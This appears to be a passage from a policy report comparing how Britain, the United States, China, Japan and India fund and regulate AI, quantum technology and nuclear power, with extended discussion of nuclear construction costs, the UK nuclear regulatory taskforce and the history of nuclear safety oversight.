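In Britain, funding for AI has been less secure than funding for nuclear power. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of planned spending on computers for AI and other research. A year later it promised up to £750 million for one of the shelved projects, a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It kept funding the Sizewell C nuclear power station throughout. Its goals for AI and quantum technology are fairly precise, however: twenty times as much public AI computing power by 2030, and quantum computers that can run a trillion operations by 2035. In November 2025 a taskforce recommended 47 changes to the nuclear rules, and ministers accepted its main argument.

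Britain has also signed an agreement that groups the technologies the way Trump's letter does. The two governments concluded the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, quantum technology and civil nuclear energy, including fusion, and it treats each differently:

- **AI:** joint research programs, and cooperation between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models.
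- **Quantum:** common ways to measure the performance of quantum computers, and exchanges between companies.
- **Nuclear:** faster approvals, with each regulator making use of the other's reviews. The two countries aimed to review a reactor design within two years and license a site within one. They also wanted to stop relying on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028.

Only the nuclear part deals directly with a licensing barrier. If a British regulator accepts American safety reviews, a company might not have to prove the same thing twice, but the regulator would depend more on the quality of those reviews.

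The deal is a memorandum of understanding, so neither government can enforce it in court. It also depends on progress in a wider trade agreement. The United States suspended the deal in December 2025, which press reports attributed to American frustration with Britain's digital services tax and food standards. It is unclear whether the two governments have formally resumed the work. Companies could still make the investments they announced during the visit, but the suspension shows that a dispute about food or taxes can hold up cooperation on reactor safety and AI testing.

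The United States signed a similar deal with Japan in October 2025. It covers AI, quantum technology and fusion, along with subjects such as space and telecommunications, but has no comparable program for licensing fission reactors.

### China, Japan and India

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. The Communist Party's Central Committee had set the plan's direction in its October 2025 recommendations, which give AI the broadest role of the three technologies. An "AI Plus" program is to spread AI through industry, public services and research. An earlier government document set a goal of more than 90 percent use for AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

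The plan includes quantum technology and fusion among the future industries that the party hopes will become new sources of growth. Quantum comes first in that group, ahead of biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion, and brain-computer interfaces. Fission appears in the passage on energy, as a clean source to develop alongside wind, solar and hydropower. The Chinese government therefore separates fusion, as an emerging technology, from fission, as an established one, more clearly than Trump did.

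The party reserved its strongest language, a call for "extraordinary measures", for breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI and quantum technology are not on that list, probably because the party was focusing on what China must still buy from abroad. García Herrero (2025), in *China's Critical Technology Surge*, likewise finds that China has matched the United States in some parts of AI and quantum computing but still depends on foreign technology, especially for chips. She also notes that state direction has caused considerable waste.

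The three technologies are hard to rank by Chinese spending because China publishes no comparable totals. Policy Circle's *Global semiconductor alliance exposes India's tech vulnerability* repeats an estimate of $15.3 billion in Chinese public investment in quantum technology as of 2022, about four times the American figure. Estimates like this mix announcements with spending and deserve little weight. The nuclear figures are easier to verify because reactors are visible. In April 2025 the Chinese government approved ten more, at a cost of about 200 billion yuan ($27 billion), and China had nearly half of the reactors under construction in the world. A new state fusion company started that July with capital of 15 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion). That is more than twice what Congress gave the Energy Department for fusion research in fiscal 2026, although the Chinese sum is not a yearly budget.

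Japan also separates fusion from fission. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government chose 17 strategic fields, beginning with AI and semiconductors. Quantum technology and fusion are separate fields, while fission falls under energy security. Japan favors AI and semiconductors in its public spending. The previous government had promised them more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of support by fiscal 2030, although much of this will pay for chip factories.

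The Japanese government has changed its goals and rules for fission more than its fission research budgets. After Fukushima, its energy plans called for relying on nuclear power as little as possible. The plan of February 2025 dropped that phrase and set a goal of getting about 20 percent of electricity from nuclear power in fiscal 2040. Since June 2025, a new law has let some reactors run for more than 60 years by not counting the time they spent shut down for reasons such as safety reviews. Japan has thus relaxed rules mainly for its old reactors, which are critical to its power supply but are not an emerging technology.

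India has no single list like the American one, and its priorities are easier to see in its national missions.

| Indian program | Public money | Main goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Energy Mission (2025) | 200 billion rupees (about $2.3 billion) | Five small reactors of Indian design by 2033 |
| IndiaAI Mission (2024) | 104 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) | Computing power, datasets and Indian models |
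| National Quantum Mission (2023) | 60 billion rupees (about $0.7 billion) | Computers with 50 to 1,000 qubits within eight years |

India's biggest change is in nuclear law. Since 1962 only the state and companies it controlled had been able to run nuclear plants. In December 2025 Parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which lets private companies build, own and operate them under license. The government keeps control of the most sensitive work, such as enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. It wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047, more than ten times India's 2025 capacity, which the state company could hardly build alone.

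The act also removed a rule that had kept foreign suppliers away. Under a 2010 law, a plant's operator could seek compensation from the supplier of faulty equipment after an accident. Now the operator can generally do so only if its contract with the supplier allows it or if someone intended to cause the damage. This makes it easier to sell reactors to India but weakens one reason for suppliers to take care. Parliament also gave the nuclear safety regulator a basis in statute, which it had lacked. One could support either of these changes, or the removal of the state monopoly, without supporting the others.

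### Two rankings of countries

Governments and journalists often use published indices to show who is ahead in critical technologies, but two of the best known have nearly opposite results. The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen et al., 2025), a project of Harvard's Belfer Center, puts the United States ahead of China in every sector it covers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, puts China first in 69 of 74 technologies (*ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, The Strategist, 2026).

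Rosenbach and colleagues scored 25 countries in five sectors, using measures such as investment, skilled people and computing power. They combined the scores using fixed weights. Semiconductors make up 35 percent of the total, AI a quarter, biotechnology a fifth, space 15 percent and quantum technology only 5 percent. Nuclear energy has no weight. They followed the White House's 2024 list, which put nuclear energy under clean energy, and might have chosen differently if they had started from the 2022 or 2026 edition.

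To set the weights, the team rated each sector from one to five on six criteria, including its geopolitical importance, its contribution to the economy and how soon it would mature. Quantum technology scored low on time to maturity. A country with a perfect score in quantum technology and nothing else would get 5 points out of 100, while one with half marks in semiconductors alone would get 17.5. The Belfer Center calls the weights "provisional" and lets readers change them on its website.

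Changing the weights can reverse the order of countries. South Korea is 5th overall in the index and France 9th, with Europe also ranked as a bloc. But the Belfer Center's report on South Korea ranks it 9th in AI and 12th in quantum technology, while the report on France ranks France 6th in AI and 7th in quantum (or 6th, in a later passage). If only these two technologies counted, France would rank above South Korea whatever weight each technology had, because it scores higher in both. South Korea's lead in the published index comes entirely from semiconductors and biotechnology, which together make up 55 percent of the total.

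Adding nuclear energy would change the order again, and the new order would depend on the measure. France would rank very high on the share of its electricity from reactors, China on new construction, and Russia on exports.

ASPI uses a much narrower measure. It counts papers among the 10 percent most cited in their field over five years, and treats this as a sign of future strength. Its headline figure gives every technology the same weight, so a field gains influence when ASPI divides it into more parts. ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025) has eight entries under AI, four under quantum and two for nuclear energy, or about 11, 5 and 3 percent of the total. One of the AI entries is about designing and making chips, and the main nuclear entry covers only fission, not fusion. ASPI's list grew out of an official Australian one, and the Australian Government still groups nuclear technologies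 with drones and robotics.

Different weights would hardly matter here. China led in 66 technologies in the December 2025 edition, and Asia Times reported that these included nuclear energy, while the United States led in quantum computing. Three months later, China had also overtaken the United States in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. That leaves quantum computing as the only one of the 14 AI, quantum and nuclear entries where the United States is first. Quantum computing would need more than half of the total weight to put the United States ahead.

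The disagreement between the indices therefore comes mostly from what they measure. American companies develop leading AI models but publish little of the research, so a count of papers misses much of their strength. Rosenbach and colleagues found that American models consistently outperformed others in tests, and they also counted the money and computers behind them. But current spending may predict who will lead in ten years less well than research does.

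The two indexes differ just as much on Japan and India. Rosenbach and colleagues rank Japan third among individual countries and India ninth, while ASPI places India in the top five for 56 technologies and Japan for only three. A minister in either country could cite one index to justify more spending, or the other to show that existing policy works. Neither index measures how safely a country develops or uses a technology, so a government could rise in both while its oversight got worse.

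## What counts as a regulatory barrier

A regulatory barrier is a legal requirement that delays an activity or makes it more expensive. A safeguard is a legal requirement that prevents harm. Most safeguards add some delay or expense, so many rules are both, and showing that a rule is a barrier does not show that it is bad.

Builders can fairly call the federal quality assurance rules for American reactors a barrier, and people living near the plants can fairly call them a safeguard. The rules require builders to document every weld, cable and component, and usually to correct any deviation before work continues. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) cites an NRC staff estimate that this adds 15 to 25 percent to construction costs. The checks matter for safety because a bad weld is very hard to find once it is behind finished concrete.

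Other requirements add cost but little benefit. Before anyone can use a new type of reactor in Britain, the government must decide that its benefits outweigh any harm to health, a step known as "justification". In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the economist John Fingleton (2025) wants to drop this step for new light-water reactors, the most common type, because other stages of approval already address the same issues.

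Officials also call fees barriers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Finalizes Fee Rule to Increase Cost Certainty* (2026) describes new caps on licensing fees as lowering "barriers". The caps do not change the safety requirements, but someone else must pay the excess when a review costs more than the cap.

### Six ways to dismantle a barrier

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeal the rule | In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order on reporting AI safety tests. |
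| Set the regulator a deadline | In May 2025 he told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. |
| Narrow the review | The same order told the NRC's independent panel of reactor experts to focus on novel or noteworthy issues. |
| Accept another body's approval | Since September 2024 companies have been able to export some quantum computers without an individual US license to countries with equivalent controls. |
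| Override state law | In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. |
| Cut staff | The May 2025 order told the NRC to cut jobs, though it could add staff for licensing new reactors. |

These methods carry different risks. Repealing a rule removes its protection along with its burden. A deadline leaves the safety standard in place, but a regulator that runs out of time must either refuse the application or approve it with less checking. Accepting another body's approval loses little protection if that body checked the same things. Overriding a state law may leave no rule at all if no federal rule replaces it. An executive order cannot override a state law on its own, because only a court or Congress can set one aside.

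Cutting reviewers at the NRC can lengthen the wait for a reactor license. Cutting the government's AI testers would reduce checking without saving time, since developers don't wait for their approval. Some advocates of nuclear reform recognize that faster licensing requires adequate staff. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) proposes ending mandatory hearings and narrowing the expert panel's work, but also asks for enough staff in the NRC's key offices. Finan (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, describes six bills with a similar mix, covering hearings, technical review, staffing and transparency. A House committee approved all six unanimously in September 2026.

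### What the phrase means for each technology

For nuclear power, "regulatory barriers" mainly means licensing. Developers also need environmental reviews. Congress is considering speeding up these reviews for infrastructure in general, but Finan points out that this would not change the NRC's own procedures.

For AI, "regulatory barrier" covers three unrelated things: state laws, permits for data centers, and the federal reporting order that Trump revoked. Data center permits deal with land, water, air pollution and power lines, so granting them faster doesn't change what a model can do or how carefully its developer tests it. State laws range from rules on automated hiring to California's requirement that the largest developers publish their safety plans. A promise to "remove barriers to AI" could therefore mean connecting data centers to power faster or ending a safety reporting requirement.

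For quantum technology, the main barriers are government purchasing rules and export controls. Rules on who may bid matter a great deal because governments are important early customers. The EU's proposal to exclude foreign-controlled companies from public quantum contracts would be a new barrier for American sellers. Export controls are meant to keep a technology away from rival states, not to protect the public from accidents, so a government that relaxes them to help its companies may weaken the lead it wants to keep.

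### The argument for removing a rule

The argument has three premises, all of which must be true: the rule causes the delay or the extra cost, the delay does society more harm than the rule prevents, and removing the rule sacrifices nothing else of value. Many opponents of nuclear power, for example, accept the first premise and say that reactors are expensive because making them safe is expensive.

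Nuclear construction is the best case for testing the argument because researchers have decades of cost data. Most researchers use the "overnight cost", which is what a plant would cost if it took no time to build and the owner paid no interest.

### Did regulation make reactors expensive?

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) begins with the overnight costs of 107 American plants. These costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design didn't lower costs either. For three of the four most common standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest, and for the fourth it was among the cheapest.

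One study of rising nuclear construction costs split the cost of a standard plant design into 61 accounts and calculated each account's share of the total increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. The federal database behind this figure lists new safety rules as a cause, but also designers' reactions to those rules, rework, poor planning and low morale, so the figure is not the cost of regulation, although people sometimes quote it that way.

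Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much safety rules contributed to rising costs only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interrupting work on site. The rest came from design changes and declining productivity, which no rule had directly required. Some of the design changes were also for safety, so this division is not exact. The containment building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 percent of the whole plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the 30 percent may not hold for other parts.

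Comparing countries is another way to look for the cause. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors built worldwide. Costs rose much faster in the United States than elsewhere, and they fell in South Korea. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

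Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, whose earlier work had found rising costs in the United States and France, disagreed in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016). They objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large expense when construction takes a decade, and that the French figures omitted €10 billion of engineering, labor and other costs. In their reading, South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern era, and its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. They also complained that they couldn't check the data, which the Breakthrough Institute now offers for download in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

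The objection about interest is right when the question is what a plant costs its owner. It matters less for comparing countries, because including interest would make the slow American projects look even worse. The point about South Korea is more serious, because so much of the optimistic conclusion depends on that one country.

Even if the international data are sound, they don't show that regulation made the difference. South Korea had one utility that built the same design repeatedly, while the United States had many utilities and several competing suppliers. Lovering and Nordhaus, who both worked on the study, now disagree about what it means. Lovering has emphasized standard designs. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Nordhaus blames regulation. His best evidence is the effect of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which the NRC introduced hundreds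 of new requirements. Reactors that were under construction at the time and opened later had median costs 2.8 times as high as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. But high inflation and falling demand for electricity were also hurting the industry in those years, and 40 percent of canceled American projects had been canceled before the accident, according to Koomey and colleagues.

The newest estimate attributes a smaller share of cost overruns to regulators. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two cost models of the same kind of American reactor entering service in 1987, one for a well-run project that took 72 months and one for a typical project that took 98. It uses a simple model to divide the typical project's extra $1.31 billion in costs (in 1987 dollars, including interest) among those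 responsible.

| Responsible party | Share of extra cost | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The regulator's share comes to about $290 million, on a plant that cost $2.5 billion before interest. These numbers are imprecise. Forsyth and colleagues assumed that the regulator was to blame for all the rework caused by incomplete designs, which probably overstates its share. But the well-run plant also had to meet the safety rules of 1987, so the comparison leaves out the cost of complying with those rules even on a good project, which could be large. Nordhaus argues that the main cost of regulation is in the designs themselves, citing the latest French reactor, which has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems.

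Regulation therefore raised American costs, probably by a lot, but none of these studies supports blaming it for most of the increase. The best-documented problem is changing the rules during construction, which can force a builder to tear out finished work. Pielke reports that federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. A government could avoid much of this damage by settling its requirements before construction starts, even if they were strict. This would help less with a project like the Vogtle plant, where the Energy Department blamed failed components, late deliveries, unfinished engineering and inexperienced workers.

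### Does the delay cost more than the harm?

Studies of construction costs don't measure the benefit of safety rules, because they leave out the accidents that rules prevent. Nordhaus thinks the benefit of the American nuclear rules was tiny. He notes that the two million people living around Three Mile Island received an average dose of about a sixth of a chest X-ray, and that long-term studies found no detectable effect on their health. But the containment building, itself an expensive safeguard, kept most of the radioactive material inside. The good safety record since then is also hard to interpret, because severe accidents are rare with or without the newer rules.

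Delay also harms health because, as Fingleton points out, a country waiting for a reactor keeps burning fossil fuels. How much this matters depends on whether faster approval would have produced a reactor sooner or the project would have stalled anyway for lack of money or trained workers.

The premise is easier to defend for very small routine doses. British regulators use a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's dose from a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, more than a hundred times as much. According to the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the target leads regulators to demand expensive upgrades that have no health benefit.

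### The British taskforce

Fingleton led the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2025 to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without making them less safe. He found that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build them. He blamed overlapping regulators, excessive caution, laws that put process before results, slow ministers, and companies with little reason to control their costs. He also accepted that regulation was "not the only factor".

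One of his examples shows how hard it can be to say what a rule causes. A nuclear operator told the taskforce that it had decided against building with factory-made modules, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would object. The regulator said nobody had asked it. Repealing a rule wouldn't have helped, because the obstacle was the company's guess about what the regulator wanted.

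Fingleton's 47 recommendations include creating a single commission to make the final decision on major nuclear questions. He also wants the government, not regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable. British law lets an operator skip a safety measure if its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, but does not define that phrase.

In March 2026 the government promised to carry out all the recommendations by the end of 2027, subject to Parliament's timetable. It will define "grossly disproportionate" in law and have the main nuclear regulator consider economic growth, climate and national security. It told everyone involved to stop any decision that "adds cost and delay with little meaningful benefit". The legal dose limits will stay the same, which supports the claim by the prime minister, Keir Starmer, that "This is not deregulation". But the plan narrows some reviews and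 drops some permits, and the new definition could reduce what operators must spend on safety.

By late September, only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress, according to a think tank's count reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). Some promised clarifications about risk were more than 90 days late.

### Is anything else lost?

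The fiercest argument about the taskforce was over protecting fish at Hinkley Point C, a large nuclear plant under construction in southwest England. The plant will draw cooling water from an estuary with protected species, and its planning approval requires measures to keep fish out of the pipes, including underwater speakers that scare them away. Newspapers reported that the speakers would cost £700 million and save less than one salmon a year.

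Those reports seem to have compared the cost of three measures with the benefit of one. *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026) gives a similar total, $926 million, for all three fish protections. The speakers cost about £50 million, according to *Attacking nature protections with fudged figures is not the solution* (MacAulay, 2025). Each year they would also save about 18 allis shad and between 100 and 528 twaite shad, both protected species. The cost per fish is still high, but far lower than the headlines suggested.

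The two sides also count different fish. Wildlife groups say the plant will kill 4.6 million fish a year. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Hinkley Point C and fish protection* says this amounts to 44 tonnes, about the catch of one small fishing boat, and that the taskforce looked only at protected species. Both figures could be correct, because most of the fish may be very small. But removing the rule will seem almost harmless only to someone who counts just the protected species, and not to someone who cares about the whole estuary.

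Even the cause of the delay is disputed. In *D&S IFCA challenges flawed evidence base and recommendations*, Devon and Severn IFCA, the local fisheries authority, blames seven years of the delay on decisions by the developer, EDF.

### A test for any rule

The British government's test is whether a decision adds cost "with little meaningful benefit", but this doesn't specify what counts as a benefit or who decides. It is better to ask more specifically which harm the rule prevents, what else would prevent it, and whether the government could correct the mistake if it was wrong to remove the rule.

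| Rule | Harm it prevents | What else would prevent it | Could a mistake be corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British "justification" of a familiar reactor type | Use of radiation without enough benefit | Other safety, environmental and planning approvals | Yes, before construction |
| Records of welds in reactor safety equipment | A hidden defect that leads to an accident | Later inspection, but only partly | With difficulty, once the plant is finished |
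| Reports on safety tests of the largest AI models | Officials learning too late of a dangerous ability | Voluntary testing, if the developer agrees | Not for a model whose weights are already public |
| Export license for a quantum computer | A rival state gaining a better machine | Controls by allies; post-quantum cryptography, for code-breaking only | Not for a machine already abroad |

Based on these answers, the justification step is the easiest to drop. Regulators should keep requiring weld records for equipment that matters to safety, though a builder could reasonably ask to keep fewer for an office block on the same site. The AI reports were probably worth keeping, because they cost little compared with training a model and the alternative depends on the developer's consent. The case for the export license is less clear, and depends on whether the buyer could get a similar machine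 from another country.

Keeping a bad rule can also do lasting damage. Britain finished a reactor in 1995 and did not start another for 22 years, by which time most of its skilled builders had retired, changed industries or moved abroad. Regulation was only one reason for the gap, but a government that repeals a rule after such a long pause cannot quickly get those workers back.

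## What safety oversight does and how it fails

A safety rule prevents harm only if somebody makes companies follow it. That is the job of safety oversight, in which someone other than the developer sets safety standards, obtains information, checks claims, and can require changes or a stop. To do this well for decades, an overseer must also learn from incidents and answer to the public. Nuclear power provides examples of all six functions, often from occasions when one of them failed.

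### The six functions

Standards define what counts as safe enough. A reactor's emergency core cooling system floods the fuel with water if the normal supply fails. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated American reactors, opened hearings on how well these systems had to work. The hearings lasted eighteen months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony (Benson, 2022, *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*). The AEC then took the rare step of applying its new criteria to reactors that already had licenses. Without such a standard, an inspector can measure a pump but has no basis for calling it too small. Offshore drilling had this gap when BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in 2011 that there had been no meaningful federal rules on cementing a deepwater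 well or testing the cement.

Regulators have to rely largely on companies for information. American operators must tell the NRC within hours about events such as an emergency shutdown. If they didn't, the NRC would find problems only where its inspectors looked. But a plant that reports more incidents than another may not be more dangerous, because it may just be more closely watched. Since 2006, each French department with a nuclear plant has had to help fund a local commission that monitors the plant and informs residents, according to *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring*. Bizet (2017) found that this monitoring made plant managers follow the reporting guidelines more closely but did not change how careful they were about safety.

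A regulator that doesn't check claims for itself may have only the company's version of the facts. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a federal appeals court ruling that the AEC had to write its own environmental impact statement and could not rely on the utility's report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made a similar mistake in 2004, when it let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The SEC chairman ended the program four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", because banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices.

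A regulator with standards, information, experts and the power to require changes or a halt can still fail to protect people if it hesitates to use that power. The NRC had all of these in late 2001, when its staff suspected cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to spare the owner expense.

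In an earlier incident at the same plant, in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged his company to send clear instructions to operators of similar reactors, but it sent none. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island. The operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

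Regulators answer to the public partly through licensing hearings, in which states and citizens can challenge a proposed reactor. Challengers seldom win. Benson cites a 1979 study by Linda Cohen, which found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. But when opponents questioned how well a plant would prevent or contain accidents, the construction permit took about 11 months longer on average. Cohen thought this was mainly because the NRC's own staff were unsure about the safety question. She thought procedural tactics mostly failed. If regulators never had to explain themselves in public, their other work could get worse for years before outsiders noticed.

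### Three kinds of independence

A regulator is independent if powerful people who dislike its decisions cannot reverse them or punish the officials responsible, except through the courts or a change in the law. It needs to be independent of the industry, whoever promotes the technology, and day-to-day politics.

Companies have more at stake in each decision than anyone else, and more to offer regulators. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) mentions well-paid later jobs, political contributions and favors to family and friends. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when such ties lead a regulator to serve the companies it oversees at the public's expense. But a regulator also needs people who understand the technology, and many of them work in the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration has long let engineers employed by Boeing approve some technical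 work on its behalf. In 2011 the oil spill commission praised this as a good example of sharing experts. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee found that conflicts of interest among these engineers had contributed.

Officials whose success depends on new reactors have a reason to treat a safety doubt as an obstacle. The usual remedy is a separate safety agency, but the US Navy made its submarines safer without one. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy divided responsibility for submarine safety. Managers control cost and schedule, but they can choose only from designs that a separate group of engineers has approved, and a safety office enforces the rules. As of 2011, the Navy had not lost any submarine certified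 under this system.

Even when a regulator is independent, a government can reasonably decide in advance how much risk is tolerable, as Fingleton wants British ministers to do. A minister pressing for the approval of one plant before an election is different, because the benefit is immediate and any accident would probably come much later. Congress therefore gave the NRC five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, no more than three of them from the same party. In formal licensing cases, they must decide on the evidence in the record and may not discuss a pending case privately with the parties. Taylor and Wolak note that such proceedings are slow and expensive, so a rich company can outlast its opponents.

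### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the AEC was responsible both for helping companies build reactors and for making sure they were safe. Benson describes a "uranium triangle" in which the AEC, the utilities and a friendly joint committee of Congress all benefited from this arrangement. The triangle began to break up around 1970. The Calvert Cliffs ruling gave opponents new ways to contest licenses, and a new AEC chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect his agency to fight its "political, social and commercial battles". During the hearings on emergency cooling, activists accused the AEC of suppressing its own staff's doubts.

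Congress split the AEC in 1974. Developing nuclear power became the job of an agency that later joined the Energy Department, and safety went to the new NRC (Rothwell, 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*). Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977.

The effect of the split is hard to isolate because regulation was already getting stricter. Reviews averaged 14 months for construction permits that the AEC issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 33 months for those that companies applied for afterwards, but reviews had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s. Benson found some evidence that the extra scrutiny helped. When a reactor's operating license review took 1 percent longer, the reactor later reported about 0.4 percent fewer safety incidents a month, after he allowed for its age, its design, and economic and political conditions. He warns that this doesn't establish cause. The incidents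 were also minor, so they may be of little use in judging the risk of a meltdown.

Devanney argues in *Conflict of interest yes please* that the AEC's double role did no harm. He points out that its late-1960s plants made some of the cheapest electricity ever and have never injured a member of the public. But those plants spent most of their working lives under the NRC, which required many changes after 1979. The AEC also issued the construction permit for the reactor that melted at Three Mile Island.

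Devanney has a better point about what a regulator with only one goal will neglect. In R Street Institute's *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, the energy analyst Josiah Neeley says the NRC would not consider it a failure if no new plant ever opened. Other critics think the NRC is too easy on the industry. *Testing the NRC* (2019) reports their complaint that the agency did nothing about the risk of fire in overfilled spent-fuel pools. Both criticisms could be right, because the owners of existing plants deal with the NRC every day and can lobby it against expensive changes, while a start-up with an unfamiliar design has much less influence.

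### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. It reported that October and blamed people and organizations more than equipment. The operators' training was poor, the manufacturer had not passed on its engineer's warning, and the NRC had concentrated on licensing equipment and paid too little attention to how people ran it. The commission also found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the NRC despite five years of formal separation.

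Kemeny and his colleagues wanted strict standards, but they warned that very long and complex regulations could harm safety if companies came to see compliance as the goal. They proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power.

Japan had a much worse failure. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, a tsunami disabled most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Parliament set up a ten-member inquiry. It held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Its findings, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the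 plant's owner, TEPCO. The report used the term "regulatory capture" for a relationship in which oversight "effectively ceases".

The inquiry noted that the main regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Regulators had told the companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all electricity, and then asked the companies to write the justification. Since 2006 both the regulators and TEPCO had known that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant's ground level could cut off its power. The regulators also failed to pass on measures that the NRC had required after the September 2001 terrorist attacks. The inquiry thought these measures might have prevented the accident. In 2012 Japan created a new regulator outside the industry ministry.

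Capture is only part of the explanation. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, was hit by a tsunami of similar height and had the same regulator, but it shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had chosen to build it on higher ground. People living near a plant can't count on its owner being more careful than the regulator requires.

### Industry policing itself

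The Kemeny Commission also told the American nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has no legal power to close a plant.

The oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how it worked around 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each nuclear site. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, but never from the utility being inspected. INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and showed them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting.

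*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains why companies accepted this. After Three Mile Island, the head of Detroit Edison told other executives that each reactor owner was a hostage of every other. The executives believed that one more accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Personal pride also helped, and one executive called the annual meeting "management by embarrassment".

Embarrassment was not enough to fix Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop the reactor. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. More inspections, meetings and stern letters changed little until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, then proposed a recovery plan, and an INPO panel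 condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

Insurance gives INPO more influence. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage at the plants, charges less for plants with better INPO grades. According to the oil spill commission, the insurer would probably drop a company that left INPO. Devanney's *Why is INPO far more effective* adds that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, made plant owners insure each other, because all of them must contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its own insurance covers.

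Bradley (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, makes a free-market case for replacing federal safety rules with insurance. Insurers have good reason to inspect plants, but they are protecting themselves only against the losses they would have to pay, and the worst accidents could cost far more than any policy covers or any owner could afford.

INPO also works in secret. At first it sent its reports to the whole industry, and Rees noticed that the inspectors were "pulling their punches" in them. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive says this made discussions more candid. It warns the NRC about serious problems, but the public never sees the grades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether an organization the industry funds can be impartial.

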